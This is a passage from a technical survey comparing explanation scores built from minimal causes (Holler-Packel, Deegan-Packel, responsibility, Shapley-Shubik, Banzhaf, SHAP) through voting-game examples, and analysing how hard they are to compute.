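This score never reverses the order given by the responsibility index for the same list of causes, and it breaks many of the ties. In the loan example, all four features have a responsibility index of 1/2 based on the minimal change sets. The steep weight ranks Age first because it belongs to three of the pairs, followed by Bank and Credit with two each and Purpose with one. But the scores are hard to read, and they shrink when someone adds a feature that the model ignores. It is clearer to report how many causes of each size contain a feature, which the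 score encodes in binary.

The weight 1 + 2⁻ᵏⁿ instead puts the number of causes before their size. A feature in more causes always scores higher, because the 2⁻ᵏⁿ terms for any feature's causes add up to less than 1. Size matters only when two features are in the same number of causes, but this tie-break is enough to meet the size requirement that the Holler-Packel count fails.

The weight in responsibility can be chosen just as freely. In *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023) replace Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other changes needed, with any "share function" that starts at 1 and falls towards 0, such as 1/2ᵏ. They average the resulting responsibility over all inputs and prove that the average satisfies their basic axioms for every share function. However, 1/2ᵏ violates their contraction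 axiom. The members of a lone change set of size three would score 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, but merging them would produce a feature that scores 1.

### Ontologies and queries with negation

An ontology is a set of general rules that a computer can combine with data, such as "a dish with a fish-based ingredient is fish-based". *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) applies weighted sums to answers that follow from the rules and data together. It treats the rules as fixed and scores only the facts. In its example, the question is whether a recipe for sole is fish-based, and the minimal supports are {f₁,f₂}, {f₃,f₄,f₅} and {f₃,f₆,f₇}.

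| Score | f₁, f₂ | f₃ | f₄, f₅, f₆, f₇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/size rule | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.243 | 0.210 | 0.076 |

The scores rank f₁ and f₃ differently, and the two demands do not determine which should rank higher, because f₁ has the smaller cause and f₃ has more causes. Changing the weight can also reverse the order. With 1/k², f₁ scores 1/4 and f₃ scores 2/9. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight for each application. They also find that weighted sums are practical to compute for some widely used kinds of ontology, but not for rules that can follow chains of links of any length.

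Queries with negation are harder because adding a fact can make a true answer false. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, by Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, extends weighted sums to both of its notions of explanation for such queries. In the fish stew example, if absent facts count, the 1/size rule gives 1/2 each to the fish in the meunière and the absence of meat from it. If only present facts count, the fish in the meunière scores 1. The fish in the pochouse, which also contains meat, scores 0 either way.

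The link to the Shapley value still holds without monotonicity. The argument about which member arrives last needs only a fixed list of sets, so we can list the accepted explanations for the full database and define the worth of a set of facts as the number of listed explanations it contains. But when only present facts count, this game no longer represents the query, because a set of facts can make the query true without containing any listed explanation. For example, the fact about fish in the pochouse does this by itself, because the fact about meat is missing from that set.

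## What scores based only on minimal causes miss

The list of minimal causes fully determines which sets of features produce the outcome. A score that adds up a weight for each minimal cause containing a feature keeps much less of this information. It reflects how many such causes there are and how large they are, but not how they overlap or whether other causes could produce the outcome without the feature.

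Three older voting indices depend on both, because they count every set in which a feature is critical, even if the set isn't minimal. Feature i is critical in a set S exactly when S contains at least one minimal cause and every minimal cause in S includes i.

### Counting every set in which a feature is critical

Let Cᵢ be the family of sets in which feature i is critical, and let n be the number of features.

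- Shapley-Shubik index: the sum of (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n! over every S in Cᵢ.
- Banzhaf index: |Cᵢ|/2ⁿ⁻¹.
- Johnston index: the sum of 1/c(S) over every S in Cᵢ, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where c(S) is the number of critical members of S.

The Shapley-Shubik weight is the probability that the members of S come first in a random order of all the features, with i last among them. The Banzhaf index is the probability that i is critical when a coin toss decides whether each other feature is in the set. It resembles the Holler-Packel count but uses critical sets instead of minimal causes. The Johnston index resembles the Deegan-Packel score because, in each set with at least one critical member, the critical members share one unit of credit.

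In the loan example, nine sets of features can reverse the refusal, and seven of them have a critical member. Four of the seven are the minimal change sets. In {Age, Purpose, Bank} and {Age, Purpose, Credit}, only Age is critical, and in {Purpose, Bank, Credit}, Bank and Credit are. Biradar and colleagues give these values:

| Index | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
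| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Johnston | 0.437 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.062 |

The Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices rank the features in the same order as the Holler-Packel count, but with wider gaps. Age scores three times as high as Purpose under the Holler-Packel count, five times as high under the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, and seven times as high under the Johnston index.

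In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik defined a member's power as depending on "the chance he has of being critical to the success of a winning coalition" (quoted by Létoffé and colleagues). This definition gives one reason to count non-minimal sets, because when a winning coalition has exactly one superfluous member, its other members are still critical.

Biradar and colleagues give another reason. A feature that can reverse an outcome alone has a Deegan-Packel score of 1, while a feature that needs any one of three partners to do so has a score of 3/2. The first feature can also reverse the outcome together with any of those partners, but these sets are not minimal, so they add nothing to its score. If there are five features and no other causes, the Banzhaf index ranks the first feature higher, with a score of 1 compared with 7/8 for the second.

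Létoffé and colleagues give two lists of minimal sufficient sets on which they find the scores unsatisfactory. The first list is {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Feature 2 has a higher Holler-Packel count than feature 1, although feature 1 is sufficient alone. The Banzhaf index, by contrast, is 61/64 for feature 1 and 3/64 for feature 2. In the second list, the pair {1,8} is sufficient, and so is feature 2 with any two of features 3 to 7. The responsibility index ranks feature 1 above feature 2 because a pair is smaller than a set of three, although feature 2 belongs to ten sets and feature 1 to only one. The Banzhaf index reverses this ranking, with 0.61 for feature 2 and 0.30 for feature 1.

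As before, the axioms behind these indices lead to different rules depending on what the scores must add up to. Biradar and colleagues cite a theorem by Peyton Young about games in which a set can be worth any number. Its main axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one game as it does in another, it must score at least as much in the first game. Together with symmetry and the null feature axiom, this leads to the Shapley value if the scores must add up to the worth of the full set, and to the Banzhaf index if they must add up to the sum of all the features' contributions, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

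### A weight of 20 that scores below a weight of 15

The voting game with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 gives its players these scores:

| Score | Weight 35 | Weight 20 | Each weight of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Deegan-Packel score | 3/2 | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Number of sets in which the player is critical | 11 | 5 | 3 |
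| Shapley-Shubik index | 54/120 | 24/120 | 14/120 |

The Holler-Packel count and the Deegan-Packel score both rank the player with 20 votes below those with 15. Players 1 and 2 have a majority together, which gives one minimal winning set. Each of the three lighter players is too weak to form a majority with player 1 alone, so two of them must join. There are three such pairs, and each lighter player is in two of them, so each gains two causes this way while player 2 gains one.

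An index satisfies local monotonicity if a player with more weight never scores less than a player with less weight. The dominance postulate extends this to games without weights by requiring a player who dominates another to score at least as much. Player i dominates player j if every winning set that contains j but not i still wins when i replaces j. Player 2 dominates player 3 here, so the two scores violate both conditions.

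Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover consider any measure of voting power that violates local monotonicity "pathological", according to Holler and Napel. In their 1995 paper *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover evaluated four indices against three paradoxes they considered crippling. The first is the violation of local monotonicity. In the donation paradox, a player gains power by giving votes away, and in the bloc paradox, a player fails to gain from merging with another who has some power. The Shapley-Shubik index avoids all three paradoxes, and the Deegan-Packel index avoids none. The Banzhaf and Johnston indices avoid the first, but each shows at least one of the other two.

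The quota-51 game also shows the other two paradoxes. If player 2 gives five votes to player 3, they swap weights, so player 2's Holler-Packel count rises from 2 to 3. If players 2 and 3 merge instead, the merged player has 35 votes and belongs to two minimal winning sets, but player 3 belonged to three before the merger.

Holler and Napel (2004), in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, question whether power has to follow weight. If it must, they ask why we shouldn't just use the weights as the measure. They would rather treat local monotonicity as a property that some games have and others lack. An index that can never show a violation cannot help anyone design a voting rule that avoids one. The Holler-Packel index doesn't show violations in every game, and it is locally monotonic whenever only four players are not null.

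Holler and Napel also point to institutions where more weight plausibly brings less power. A party in the middle of the political spectrum can decide more votes than a slightly larger party at the edge. At the International Monetary Fund, 184 member countries voted in 24 groups, each with one director. Versions of the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices that account for such groups violate local monotonicity too.

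The dispute is partly about what an index should measure. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover bases his criticism of Holler's index on the distinction between influence over the outcome and an expected share of a payoff. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call these I-power and P-power. In *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*, Holler classifies his index as a measure of I-power and argues that violating local monotonicity can be an asset, especially if the outcome is a public good.

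For explaining a prediction, Felsenthal and Machover have the better case. Holler and Napel's most convincing examples depend on facts outside the simple game, such as ideology, which features lack, or group membership. Within the game, player 2 can do everything that player 3 can do in a winning set. The Holler-Packel count correctly gives player 3 three minimal causes and player 2 two, but it would be a mistake to conclude that player 3 has more influence.

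A result from machine learning supports ranking by weight. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues measure a feature's influence by how often changing it alone changes the classification, across all inputs. For yes-or-no features, this is the unnormalised Banzhaf index. They also show that when a classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one feature has at least as much influence as another exactly when its weight is at least as large in absolute value.

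A score based only on minimal causes can still respect dominance, as the responsibility index does. Suppose i dominates j, and let S be a smallest cause that contains j. Either S also contains i, or replacing j with i gives a winning set of the same size. In the second case, the new set contains a cause that includes i, because the other members of S are not a winning set on their own. So i's smallest cause is no larger than j's, and i's responsibility index is at least as high.

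The steep weight 2⁻ᵏⁿ, which lets no number of larger causes outweigh a smaller one, also respects dominance. The proof compares the two features' causes size by size, starting with the smallest. As long as i and j have equally many causes at every smaller size, replacing j with i turns each of j's causes at the current size into a cause of i. If the new set contained a smaller cause, swapping i back to j in that cause would give a cause strictly inside the original one, which is impossible. So at the first size where their numbers differ, i has more.

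The weight 1/k², where k is the size of the cause, restores the order in the quota-51 game, but no positive weight that depends only on size does so in every game. In a game with a quota of 12 and six players of weights 9, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, player 2, who has weight 3, belongs only to {1,2} and scores 1/4 under 1/k². Each player of weight 2 belongs to three sets of three and scores 3/9, which is higher. A weight that falls faster with size gives the wrong order in a similar game with more light players.

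### Scores in a game and its dual

The dual of the quota-51 game has a quota of 50, and its Holler-Packel counts are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Player 2 ranks below player 3 in the original game but above player 3 in the dual. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts the minimal groups that can pass a proposal or those that can block it.

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices are the same in both games. Létoffé and colleagues prove this with a pairing:

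1. Suppose i is critical in S in the original game, so S wins and S∖{i} loses.
2. Let T = (N∖S) ∪ {i}. The complement of T is S∖{i}, which loses, so T wins in the dual game.
3. The complement of T∖{i} is S, which wins, so T∖{i} loses in the dual. Hence i is critical in T.
4. Applying the same step to T gives back S, so the pairing is one-to-one, and i is critical in equally many sets in the two games. This proves the result for the Banzhaf index.
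5. T has n − |S| + 1 members. Putting this size into the Shapley-Shubik weight exchanges the factors (|S| − 1)! and (n − |S|)!, so S and T have equal weights.

The argument fails for the Johnston index because S and T can have different numbers of critical members. Létoffé and colleagues use the function "x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄))" with every feature set to true. Its minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and its minimal change sets are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

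| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count, sufficient sets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel count, change sets | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Johnston index × 8, sufficiency game | 17/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Johnston index × 8, change game | 5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index × 8, either game | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik index, either game | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Feature 1 belongs to every sufficient set, and changing it alone can reverse the output, but counting change sets ranks feature 2 above it. The Johnston index changes in value but keeps the order, and Létoffé and colleagues do not settle whether it always keeps the order.

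They list agreement between the two games as a desirable property, partly because the change sets can be easier to find than the sufficient sets. But an index with this property can't distinguish functions whose sufficiency games are dual, such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" when all three features are true. Each feature has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/4 under both functions. An applicant therefore can't learn from either index whether any one of three qualifications was enough or all three were needed. The responsibility index based on sufficient sets is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

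### Splitting a feature into several

Suppose the only minimal cause is {1,2}, and we replace feature 2 with k interchangeable copies, any one of which can take its place. Feature 1 now has k minimal causes, one with each copy. Its Holler-Packel count rises from 1 to k and its Deegan-Packel score from 1/2 to k/2, while each copy has the same score that feature 2 had. With ten copies, feature 1 appears ten times as important as each copy, although its function has not changed.

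Feature 1's Shapley-Shubik index also rises, from 1/2 to k/(k + 1), and its Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Some increase makes sense, because feature 1 is still indispensable and no single copy is. But these indices cannot exceed 1, whereas the other two scores grow without limit. Feature 1's responsibility index stays at 1/2.

In the dual game, the minimal causes are {1} and the set of all k copies. Feature 1's Holler-Packel count, Deegan-Packel score and responsibility index are all 1 for every k, and the copies' Deegan-Packel scores add up to 1, the score feature 2 had before it was copied. So the effect of copying a feature on scores based on minimal causes depends on whether the copies can replace each other or have to act together.

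Something similar happens when programmers prepare data for a model. They often replace a categorical feature, such as the purpose of a loan, with a yes-or-no column for each possible value, and exactly one of these columns is "yes". Biradar and colleagues point out that SHAP scores each column separately, while their own method can score the whole feature.

The loan example shows the effect of this difference when Purpose is split into such columns and only valid inputs are allowed. The applicant has "yes" for real estate and "no" for education. Fixing either value rules out an education loan, so the minimal sufficient set {Purpose, Bank, Credit} becomes two sets, each with one of these columns in place of Purpose. The sets {Age, Bank} and {Age, Credit} remain. Columns for other purposes are null.

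| Score | Age | Bank and Credit, each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count, one feature for Purpose | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel count, separate columns | 2 | 3 | 1 for each of two columns |
| Deegan-Packel score, one feature for Purpose | 1 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Deegan-Packel score, separate columns | 1 | 7/6 | 1/3 for each of two columns |
| Shapley-Shubik index, one feature for Purpose | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
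| Shapley-Shubik index, separate columns | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.033 for each of two columns |

The bank's rules and the applicant are the same, but Age falls from first place to below Bank and Credit under the Deegan-Packel score. The Shapley-Shubik index also changes, but Age stays first. If the columns could vary independently, only the education column would matter, and the scores would be the same as before. Anyone who uses minimal causes should therefore decide what counts as one feature before calculating the scores, and preferably group columns that describe the same thing.

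### Which features work together

Features can have the same scores in two games with different minimal causes. Suppose the minimal causes are {1,2} and {3,4} in one game, and {1,3} and {2,4} in another. Each feature belongs to one pair in each game. In both games, its Holler-Packel count is 1, its Deegan-Packel score and responsibility index are 1/2, its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/4, its Banzhaf index is 3/8 and its Johnston index is 3/16. If these minimal causes are change sets, altering features 1 and 2 reverses the outcome in the first game but not in the second.

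Any score that satisfies symmetry has this problem. Exchanging the names of features 2 and 3 turns one game into the other, and within each game, any feature can be mapped to any other by a renaming that leaves the causes unchanged, so all eight scores must be equal. This argument uses the full symmetry axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that a weaker version, common in modern textbooks, requires equal scores only for features that can replace each other in every set. The weaker version does not cover features 1 and 3 in the first game, since {1,2} wins and {2,3} loses.

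The features with the highest scores therefore need not form a cause. Let the minimal change sets be {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6}. Features 1 and 2 have the highest scores under every rule except the responsibility index, which gives all six features 1/2. But altering only features 1 and 2 does not change the outcome, because feature 1 must be altered together with 3 or 4, and feature 2 together with 5 or 6.

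Reporting how many causes contain each pair of features would distinguish the first two games, but it would not always be enough. For example, the sets {1,2,3}, {1,5,6}, {2,4,6} and {3,4,5} contain the same pairs as {4,5,6}, {2,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,2,6}, with each pair appearing once in each list, but the two lists have no set in common. A user who needs to know which combinations work has to see at least some of the causes as well as the scores.

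### What the alternatives get wrong

A feature's critical sets depend on every cause in the game, so its Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices can change even when the causes that contain it do not. The Shapley-Shubik ranking of two features can even reverse when causes containing neither feature are added. Bienvenu and colleagues consider this confusing for non-expert users, since the database facts responsible for the change may share no minimal support with either feature.

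Another difficulty is that Shapley-Shubik scores have a fixed total, so any new relevant fact takes its share from the others. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, trace a similar confusion through the history of voting theory, where writers treated influence as a fixed payoff to divide among the voters. The Banzhaf index has no fixed total, but a feature's score still depends on causes that do not involve that feature.

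The version of the loan model with only the first two approval rules illustrates the dependence. Age belongs to two causes instead of three, but its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 0.417 to 0.667, its Banzhaf index from 0.625 to 0.75, and its Johnston index from 0.437 to 0.5. Biradar and colleagues report that the Banzhaf and Johnston indices fall, to 0.375 and 0.25. These figures are half the correct ones, apparently because the calculation leaves out the sets that contain the null feature Bank but still divides by 8, as if Bank were included.

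They treat the rise as a flaw in the Shapley-Shubik index, but it is also defensible. In the original model, the applicant could reverse the refusal by changing Bank and Credit without changing Age, whereas every reversal in the new model requires changing Age. The Holler-Packel count falls from 3 to 2 because there are fewer ways to reverse the refusal using Age, and the other indices rise because Age has become necessary. An auditor could reasonably want to know either of these facts.

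Létoffé and colleagues state that the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies minimal monotonicity, but they use the name for a different condition than Biradar and colleagues do. Under their condition, if every minimal cause containing feature i also contains feature j of the same model, j must score at least as much as i. All the scores discussed here meet this condition, because j is then critical wherever i is. The Shapley-Shubik index violates Biradar and colleagues' condition, which compares one feature across two games.

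The indices are also harder to explain. A user needs no background to understand "This feature is in three of the four smallest changes that would reverse the decision." To interpret a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.417, the user has to imagine adding features in a random order, and Bienvenu and colleagues doubt that users would find this intuitive. They note that Shapley designed his value for quantities with a unit, such as money, and that turning "true" and "false" into 1 and 0 doesn't give them a unit.

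### Shapley values of the sufficiency game

SHAP also uses Shapley values but applies them to a different game. The worth of a set S is the model's expected output when the features in S have their actual values and the others are random. Létoffé and colleagues argue that this choice of game, rather than the Shapley value itself, makes SHAP scores misleading.

One of their examples is a model with two yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. The input to explain is (1,1), with output 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this output, and changing only feature 2 cannot affect it. So {1} is the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal change set, which makes feature 2 null.

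If all inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 5/4 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing feature 1 raises the expectation by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 0, even though it is the only feature that matters for this output. Fixing feature 2 raises the expectation by 1/2 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second. Its SHAP score is therefore 1/4, the full difference between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4, even though it is a null feature.

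SHAP scores correctly describe how the average output changes as one learns the feature values, but many users read a score of 0 as "unimportant for this prediction", and here that reading is wrong. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same defect, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

They propose keeping the Shapley value but replacing the game. A set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, so the score is the Shapley-Shubik index of the sufficiency game. They call the results corrected SHAP scores. In the example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

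The new game has the three required properties. First, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is null. Second, adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's worth, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel out as they did for feature 1. Third, renaming the outputs does not change the scores, as long as no other output gets the same name as the one being explained. The outputs also do not have to be numbers, unlike in SHAP, which averages them.

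A smaller correction would keep the averages but replace the output with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues found in their earlier paper that this version can still give null features nonzero scores. Suppose a model approves unless x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the input is again (1,1). The only minimal sufficient set is {1}, so feature 2 is null. Yet fixing x₂ = 1 before x₁ lowers the probability of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, which gives feature 2 a score of −1/8. To exclude such cases, a set's worth must depend on whether fixing its features guarantees the prediction, not on how probable the prediction becomes.

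Bienvenu and colleagues suggest repairing SHAP differently, by giving each feature a weighted sum over the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. The two proposals use the same game and agree on which features score 0. They differ in all the ways that the Shapley-Shubik index differs from the Deegan-Packel score. The corrected SHAP scores respect dominance and are the same for the change game, but they always add up to 1, and each feature's score depends on causes that do not involve it. Létoffé and colleagues know of no algorithm that computes these scores exactly in time polynomial in the number of features, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling.

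## How many minimal causes there are and why counting them is hard

One pass through the list of minimal causes is enough to compute the Holler-Packel count or the Deegan-Packel score. But the list may be far too long to write down, and there is often no known fast way to count its entries.

### The longest possible list

No minimal cause contains another. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that n features can therefore have at most "n choose n/2" minimal causes, which is the number of ways to choose half of the features (rounding down if n is odd).

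To prove this, add the features one at a time in some order and look at the sets this produces: the first feature, the first two, and so on. Each set contains the ones before it, so at most one of them is a minimal cause. A cause with k members comes up in k!(n − k)! of the n! orders, because its members must come first, in any order, and the other features follow in any order. Adding these numbers over all the causes counts each order at most once, so the total is at most n!. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k of n features. Dividing by n! gives

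the sum of 1/C(n, |S|) over all minimal causes S ≤ 1.

C(n, k) is largest when k is half of n, so every term is at least 1/C(n, n/2), and there can be at most C(n, n/2) terms.

The bound is 184,756 minimal causes for 20 features and 155,117,520 for 30. A vote among 20 equal members with a quota of 10 reaches the 20-feature bound, and each member belongs to 92,378 minimal causes. If no cause has more than three features, the same inequality gives much lower bounds of 1,140 causes for 20 features and 4,060 for 30.

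Sperner's bound also shows that an exact count can require a very large number of tests if the only way to learn about the function is to test whether a set wins. Take 20 features, and suppose that every set of more than 10 wins and every set of fewer than 10 loses. The sets of exactly 10 can win or lose in any combination, since none contains another. If all of them win, there are 184,756 minimal causes, and if all but one win, there are 184,755. Someone who has tested all but one of these sets and found that they all win still can't tell which count is right. A faster exact method therefore has to use information about how the function is built, such as a formula or a set of voting weights.

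### A short list with a long dual

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant satisfies any one of k rules. Each rule has two conditions, no two rules share a condition, and the applicant meets every condition. The minimal sufficient sets are the k pairs of conditions. Reversing the approval requires changing one condition from each pair, so there are 2ᵏ minimal change sets. With 20 rules, there are 20 minimal sufficient sets but 1,048,576 minimal change sets.

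The imbalance reverses if the bank instead requires at least one condition from each pair. An applicant who meets every condition then has k minimal change sets and 2ᵏ minimal sufficient sets.

The numbers multiply because the pairs have no features in common. Bergougnoux, Capelli and Kanté (2018) show in *Counting Minimal Transversals of β-Acyclic Hypergraphs* that each minimal hitting set of several unconnected families combines one minimal hitting set from each family, and that every such combination counts. Both lists can be long. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* uses a function that starts as "x₁ or x₂" and grows by repeatedly replacing f with "(f and f) or (f and f)", with new variables in each copy. After three replacements, the function has 128 variables and 32,768 minimal causes, and its dual has 16,384 minimal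 causes.

A long list can still be easy to count. In the example with 20 rules, each condition belongs to half of the change sets, so its Holler-Packel count is 524,288. Every change set has 20 members, so its Deegan-Packel score is 524,288/20, or 26,214.4.

*Spanning connectivity games* (2009) gives a less obvious example. The features are the links of a network, and a set of links wins if it connects every point to every other. The minimal causes are the spanning trees, which connect all the points without any spare links. A network of ten points with a link between every pair has 45 links and 100 million spanning trees. But Kirchhoff's theorem gives the number of spanning trees as a determinant, which a computer can calculate quickly. The Holler-Packel count of a link is this number minus the number of spanning trees left after removing the link. In the ten-point network, it is 20 million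 for every link. Each of that network's spanning trees has nine links, so dividing the count by nine gives the Deegan-Packel score.

### Four tasks

Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The corresponding class for counting is #P, which consists of problems that ask how many solutions there are, where a fast algorithm can check each solution. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P.

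Finding one minimal cause is easy if there is a fast way to check whether a set wins. One can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, removing each feature that the set can win without. One pass is enough because a critical feature stays critical as the set shrinks. The result depends on the order in which the features are tried. In the game with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, going from player 1 to player 5 leads to {2,3,4,5}, while going from player 5 to player 1 leads to {1,2}.

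Finding a smallest minimal cause can be much harder. In a weighted game, it is enough to add players from heaviest to lightest until their total weight reaches the quota. But if we know only the minimal causes of the dual game, we have to find a smallest hitting set for them, which is NP-hard even if all the sets are pairs. Such pairs are the edges of a graph whose vertices are the features, and a hitting set is then a vertex cover, a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. *On the complexity of counting feedback arc sets* (2019) lists counting the smallest vertex covers as complete for a class that contains #P and is probably larger. A fast algorithm can check that a set is a vertex cover, but there is no known fast way to check that no smaller one exists.

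Deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal cause is NP-complete for weighted games. Prasad and Kelly (1990) proved this in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*, where the equivalent problem is deciding whether a player's power index is above zero. The responsibility index is therefore also hard to compute for these games, because finding the smallest minimal cause that contains a given feature is at least as hard as deciding whether any minimal cause contains it. The smallest minimal cause overall is easy to find.

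Counting the minimal causes that contain a feature is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. It can be much harder, since counting may be #P-complete even when it is obvious whether any exist.

### Counting minimal causes in weighted games

Biradar and colleagues prove that the Holler-Packel count is #P-complete even for weighted voting games. The count is in #P because minimal causes are easy to check. A set is a minimal cause if its weight reaches the quota but would fall short without its lightest member.

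To show that the count is #P-hard, they use the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with the same total. Counting the groups that have exactly half the total is #P-complete. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total is 10, and the groups that add up to 5 are {1,4} and {2,3}, the two halves of a single equal split. The proof turns these groups into minimal causes:

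1. Create a player for each number, with that number as its weight.
2. Add a player P with weight 1, and set the quota at 6, one more than half of the original total.
3. Suppose P belongs to a minimal cause. The other members weigh at least 5, because they reach 6 with P's help, and less than 6, because they lose without P. So they weigh exactly 5.
4. Conversely, take any group that weighs exactly 5 and add P. The new set weighs exactly 6, so it wins, and it loses if any member leaves.

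If we name the other players by their weights, the minimal causes that contain P are therefore {1,4,P} and {2,3,P}, so P's Holler-Packel count is 2. The game's other three minimal causes are {3,4}, {2,4} and {1,2,3}.

The same steps work for any list of numbers with an even total, and a list with an odd total has no equal splits to count. Setting up the game takes only a few additions, so a fast algorithm for the Holler-Packel count would give a fast algorithm for counting the solutions of the partition problem, and therefore for every problem in #P.

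The construction also shows why recognising a null feature is hard. P is null exactly when the numbers have no equal split. For example, 2, 2, 2 and 4 also add up to 10, but they are all even, so no group of them adds up to 5 and P belongs to no minimal cause.

For the Deegan-Packel score, Biradar and colleagues use a version of the partition problem in which every solution has the same number of members, k. Counting the solutions is still #P-complete. Each of P's minimal causes has k + 1 members, so P's score is the number of solutions divided by k + 1. In the example, k is 2 and the score is 2/3. Computing the score is therefore #P-hard, but it is not #P-complete because #P contains only functions with whole-number values.

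The proof also works for other scores. If a cause's weight w depends only on its size, P's score is the number of solutions times w(k + 1), so every such weighted sum of minimal causes with positive weights is #P-hard to compute for weighted games. The proof also covers the Banzhaf index, which Prasad and Kelly had already shown to be #P-complete for these games. No player weighs less than P, so if P is critical in a set, all the other members are too. P is therefore critical only in its minimal causes.

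These results rely on large weights. If the quota is a small whole number, an algorithm can count quickly by keeping a table of how many sets reach each total.

### Different descriptions of the same game

How hard each task is depends on how the game is described. In this table, "immediate" means a single pass through the list is enough.

| Task | Minimal causes listed | Dual's minimal causes listed | Weights and quota given |
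|---|---|---|---|
| Find one minimal cause | immediate | fast | fast |
| Find a smallest one | immediate | NP-hard | fast |
| Decide whether a feature is in any | immediate | immediate | NP-complete |
| Count those that contain a feature | immediate | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute the Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik index | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, works out many of these cases. Every index in the table is fast to compute if the input lists all the winning sets rather than only the minimal ones, but mostly because that input is so long. For example, a game with 40 players and one minimal cause of 20 members has 2²⁰ winning sets, over a million.

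Computing the Banzhaf index from only a list of the minimal causes is #P-complete. The proof again uses a graph whose edges are the minimal causes, each a pair. A set loses if it contains no edge, which means the vertices outside it form a vertex cover. There are therefore as many losing sets as vertex covers, and counting vertex covers is #P-complete. *A Dichotomy Theorem for Polynomial Evaluation* (2009) proves this even for bipartite graphs, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups.

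Aziz then adds one new player to every minimal cause. This player is critical in a set exactly when the other members win the original game, so the number of sets in which it is critical equals the number of winning sets in the original game. For example, let the minimal causes be {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Of the 16 subsets of the four players, 8 win. If we add player 5 to each cause, player 5 belongs to three minimal causes but is critical in 8 sets. We can count the minimal causes containing player 5 directly from the list, but there is no known fast way to count the sets in which it is critical when there are hundreds of players.

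Aziz conjectured that computing the Shapley-Shubik index was #P-complete but left the problem open. The answer follows from a theorem in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023). The theorem covers any class of functions where replacing a feature with several copies, any of which can take its place, always gives another function in the class. For such a class, computing Shapley values is as hard as counting winning sets. Lists of pairs form such a class, because copying a feature only turns a pair into several pairs. Counting the winning sets for a list of pairs is #P-complete, as Martínez-Naredo, Mencía and colleagues (2026) note in *Shapley-Shubik Attribution from Minimal Subsets*, so computing the Shapley-Shubik index for such a list is #P-hard.

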